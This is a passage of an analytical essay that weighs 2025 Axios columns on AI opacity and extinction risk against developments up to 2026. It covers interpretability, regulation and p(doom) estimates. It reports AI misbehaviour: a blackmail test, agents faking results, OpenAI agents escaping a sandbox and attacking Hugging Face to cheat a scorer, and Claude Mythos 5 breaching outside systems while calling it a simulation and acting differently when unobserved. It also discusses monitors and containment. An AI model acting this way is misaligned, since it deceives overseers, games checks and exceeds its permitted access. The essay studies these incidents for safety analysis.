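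So "no one knows why" was a fair description of the blackmail in June 2025, when Anthropic itself wasn't sure where the behaviour came from, but it is too strong now. The column's description of the behaviour was misleading from the start. Axios wrote in its opening lines that the models occasionally "make things up, or even threaten their users", as if these were faults of the same kind. Chatbots give real users false information every day, but the engineer whom Claude threatened was a character in a test, and the emails were invented, as Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) had reported 17 days earlier. Although VandeHei and Allen mention the test in the middle of the column, their first and last lines present the threats as everyday behaviour.

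### Interpretability at the end of 2026

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years it would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models, like an MRI scan for AI. As part of his evidence, he cited an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He worried that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before these diagnostic tools were ready.

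Since then, two of the leading teams have turned away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, whose long-term aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate real misbehaviour by its models. Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading what they write.

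Sparse autoencoders are still in use, but they produce too much to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains that even a short conversation can yield thousands or millions of feature activations, many of them for dull matters such as grammar. Anthropic's researchers tried averaging a model's activity over a whole reply before looking for features. In one example, an assistant wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The usual method mostly found features for digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version found a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles. These are early results from a small model.

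*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a newer method that describes a model's internal activity in plain English instead of as a list of features. The researchers train two copies of a model together. One turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. The more accurate the rebuilt snapshot, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Such cases matter when interpreting a perfect score on a blackmail test, because a model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so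 the researchers had to confirm their findings by other means.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening.

Anthropic will probably miss its 2027 goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models. It already monitors them with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The retreat from complete explanation doesn't by itself count against the goal, because Amodei promised detection, and a doctor can detect a disease without understanding everything about the body. The deadline for his longer-term bet is 2030 at the earliest.

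## Does not understanding a model make it dangerous?

Boiled down, the argument of the two June columns has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The makers cannot explain in any detail why their models do what they do.
2. The models are becoming more capable, and the companies want them to work more independently.
3. Competition, especially with China, discourages everyone from slowing down.
4. No outside body can stop a company from releasing a model.
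5. So little would prevent a model from going rogue.

The first premise is sound as long as it keeps the words "in any detail". The second premise was partly a forecast in June 2025, and it has come true. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, studied the agents that four leading companies use internally. According to The Decoder, METR reported in May 2026 on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes faking results or trying to hide what they had done.

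The third premise is only partly true. Amodei largely shared it in 2025, when he compared slowing down for safety to trying to stop a freight train with a toe. But he thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible". OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Eight days later the company released GPT-6 Astra. So a bad enough scare can slow a company's training, but this one didn't keep a more powerful model off the market for long.

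The fourth premise was true when VandeHei and Allen wrote it. Companies were voluntarily showing their models' capabilities to only a few people in government. The clause in Trump's budget bill would have weakened the states as well, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove it. Opponents had included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The vote is hard to reconcile with the column's claim, three weeks earlier, that there was "no sign" of anyone demanding more scrutiny. But it only left the states free to make rules, without giving anyone the power to block a model.

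The fight over state AI laws continued in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order against them. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the order did not itself override any state law, but it led to a Justice Department task force that would challenge them in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft that would suspend state laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also override state laws, but in exchange would let Washington block unsafe models. VandeHei and Allen had found that the government lacked this power, and in September 2026 it was still only a proposal.

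The argument moves from evidence to conjecture at its conclusion. If all four premises are true, people might fail to stop a rogue model, but it doesn't follow that any model would go rogue. To fill that gap, VandeHei and Allen suggest that a model might act on its own calculated self-interest, and they point to *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI employees helped write. According to Axios, it explains how ignorance of the models could, in theory, turn catastrophic in less than two years, and is "built on current data" about how fast models improve. Such data can support a forecast of what models will be able to do. But it can't show what goals models will pursue, or that people will press on despite signs of acute danger, as *AI 2027* warns. A scenario is also a chain of events, and each added event makes the whole less likely, however plausible the story feels.

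### From ignorance to danger

Not understanding a model doesn't in itself make it dangerous. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nuclear weapons are dangerous even though engineers understand them very well. But a lack of understanding removes one way of finding out whether a model is dangerous. Amodei argues that makers who can't see a model's internal mechanisms can't predict harmful behaviour well, and therefore struggle to rule it out.

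Aspirin's makers could test it in trials without knowing how it worked. Drug trials are informative because a drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. Its makers cannot resolve this by asking the model, since a deceptive model would lie.

But the same lack of understanding hides any evidence that the risk is small. It should therefore make people less sure of any estimate of the risk, high or low. It isn't a reason to raise the estimate, though VandeHei and Allen use it as one. It can still justify caution, because releasing a dangerous model may be much worse than delaying a safe one. But that argument is about the stakes, and it works only if there is some independent reason to take the harm seriously.

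Opacity even slows the adoption of AI in some settings. Amodei notes that businesses keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical jobs because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes. Opacity is also a legal obstacle in mortgage assessment, where the law requires an explanation for each decision.

The companies reply that people can control what they don't fully understand, and the best-known version of this argument is Altman's comparison with the human brain. The argument has some merit, but people have long experience of how humans behave, and one untrustworthy person can do only so much in a day. A new model has hardly any track record, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. The argument also depends on testing that covers the situations that matter, and two sets of incidents in 2026 offer evidence on whether it does.

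### What went wrong in 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on very difficult problems in an environment without internet access. The agents found flaws in OpenAI's systems, got online and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had turned a file-sharing system into a message board. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, counted 1,200 agents on the board and 700 that took part in the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

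By then the agents had found a way to produce the answers by cheating. The investigators told Forlini that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI's scorer never made the check the agents were trying to get past, so the attack did not raise their scores.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a password or key leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that the exercise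 was a simulation.

In July, Anthropic had largely accepted Claude's account of that, but by September it no longer did. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with stronger hints that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. An automated monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when the reasoning was removed. These results support Amodei's point about asking a deceptive model, though Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. It calls the problem "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

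Poor containment did the most to turn this behaviour into harm. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT made the model up to a hundred or more times less likely to compromise infrastructure. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, similarly calls the OpenAI case more a containment story than an attacker story. All this favours the companies' claim that they can tame models without fully understanding them, because these tools would probably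 have worked and using them doesn't require tracing a model's circuits.

Containment doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out, but their training might. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced it. Anthropic tested this kind of explanation in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. A version of Claude trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This is decent evidence that a habit of cheating on tests can lead to worse behavior, though the simulation may be too simple to predict how the ordinary models would behave in real conditions.

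So the companies did lack understanding, but mostly of what their training had taught the models. They could learn much of that from the models' behaviour and written reasoning, but they learned it too late. Anthropic's checks before release didn't reveal misbehaviour this serious, partly because it had never tried an exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about what was real. Altman's confidence in well-tested behaviour looks less justified after that. Anthropic also looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and couldn't find one. Looking inside the model helped only a little. It "weakly suggested" that what Mythos 5 wrote sometimes differed from its internal state.

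It is harder to establish that haste was a cause. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand what was happening. They repaired the system and the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI attributes this to weaknesses in how it passed on and responded to early warnings. It might have caught the problem if it had moved more slowly, but it might also have done so at the same speed with better procedures.

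The incidents also change the meaning of the counter-evidence in the 9 June column. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, reported that the accuracy of models such as OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell to zero once problems became complex enough. If models can't really reason, they seem unlikely to outwit people, but they could still do damage with the problems they can handle, and they can now handle harder ones. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws and combined them into a working attack. An agent that can't do its task and won't give up may also be more dangerous than one that succeeds. The trouble came from the 198 problems, out of 898 in the set, that OpenAI's models had never solved. These accounted for 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the message board.

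Amodei wrote in 2025 that two kinds of evidence were missing: dangerous behaviour that had emerged without researchers contriving it, and a general tendency to deceive in order to gain power. The 2026 incidents supply the first but much less of the second. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Some of OpenAI's agents drifted away from their own problems and began collecting passwords and access for what they called the "swarm". This is as close as either case comes to seeking power, but other agents read the board and refused to join.

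### Mystery and responsibility

Salvaggio accuses the AI industry of using the black box to create "useful confusion about what can and cannot be known". Companies know their training data and the hidden instructions that steer a chatbot, because they choose both, and they decide how much of either to disclose. He gives the example of Grok, which Elon Musk had promised would seek to understand the universe. Its distinctive character came from a line of plain English telling it to be "truthful and based". Salvaggio also argues that awe is good for business, because without it a technology that its makers can't control is just a shoddy product. He thinks fear of doom draws attention away from the people AI systems harm now.

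He accepts Altman's comparison with the brain "in one sense" but uses it to criticize the companies. If people can trust a mind they can't read because they know it follows rules, he argues, then the public needs to know the rules, and the companies keep them secret.

The charge is fair, but AI makers still don't fully understand their models, and Salvaggio himself calls interpretability a real area of research. Anthropic's assessment contains an example of each problem. Its researchers couldn't fully explain Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but they could identify a decision that had probably made it worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one of them with exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure rather than getting around a legitimate obstacle. It released the other version, largely because employees found it much more usable, and now calls leaving the exercises out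 a mistake. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack but, as Forlini points out, left out the instructions it had given the agents, which can be found without interpretability research.

VandeHei and Allen complained that companies share too little with Congress and outsiders. But they presented the problem as a gap in everyone's knowledge, so they paid little attention to what the companies know but don't publish.

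### The odds of catastrophe

The 9 June column quotes Musk as saying that AI is "a significant existential threat" and that there is a 10-20% chance "that it goes bad". A week later this had become a risk "as high as 20% that AI could destroy the world". That is a possible reading of "goes bad", given his remark about an existential threat, but he didn't say "destroy the world".

Amodei's 10-25% estimate changed in a similar way when others repeated it. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Logan Bartlett that this was roughly the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023). Such a catastrophe could be extinction, but it could also be a collapse or a permanent tyranny that most people survive. NewsBusters restated the remark as a one-in-four chance of "wiping out humanity". VandeHei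 and Allen similarly defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity and listed Amodei's figure under it.

In September 2025 VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom) in person. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed outcome and suggests that he was speaking loosely.

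Other people have estimated the chances of different outcomes. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead at 10-20% (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls "doom" a catch-all, and reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize-winning pioneer of the field, puts the chance of extinction at 10-20%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10% while publicly backing a researcher who had resigned from the company with a warning.

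When VandeHei and Allen wrote in June 2025 that "the very makers of AI" see a 1 in 10 or 1 in 5 chance of human extinction, they were relying on two makers, Musk and Amodei, and quoted neither giving a figure for extinction. Pichai called the underlying risk "pretty high" but gave no number. He also argued that people are more likely to rally against the risk as it rises, so the odds depend partly on how seriously people take them.

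VandeHei and Allen then asked, "Would you get on a plane at those odds?" The comparison is loose because airline accident rates come from millions of flights, and there is no record of superintelligent AIs from which to calculate a similar rate. A p(doom) is one person's degree of belief, and inside a lab, as Axios later acknowledged, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People can also avoid the risk of a plane crash by not flying, but they would share in any AI catastrophe even if they never used AI. VandeHei and Allen's follow-up question, whether you would build such a plane and let others on, is therefore the better one.

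The airplane comparison works without exact figures, because no regulator would let a plane fly with even a 1% chance of crashing. The comparison's larger flaw is that it suggests the danger lies in the models people already use, though the estimates are mostly about more powerful future models. Axios improved it in September 2026 by imagining Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe, and adding that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe.
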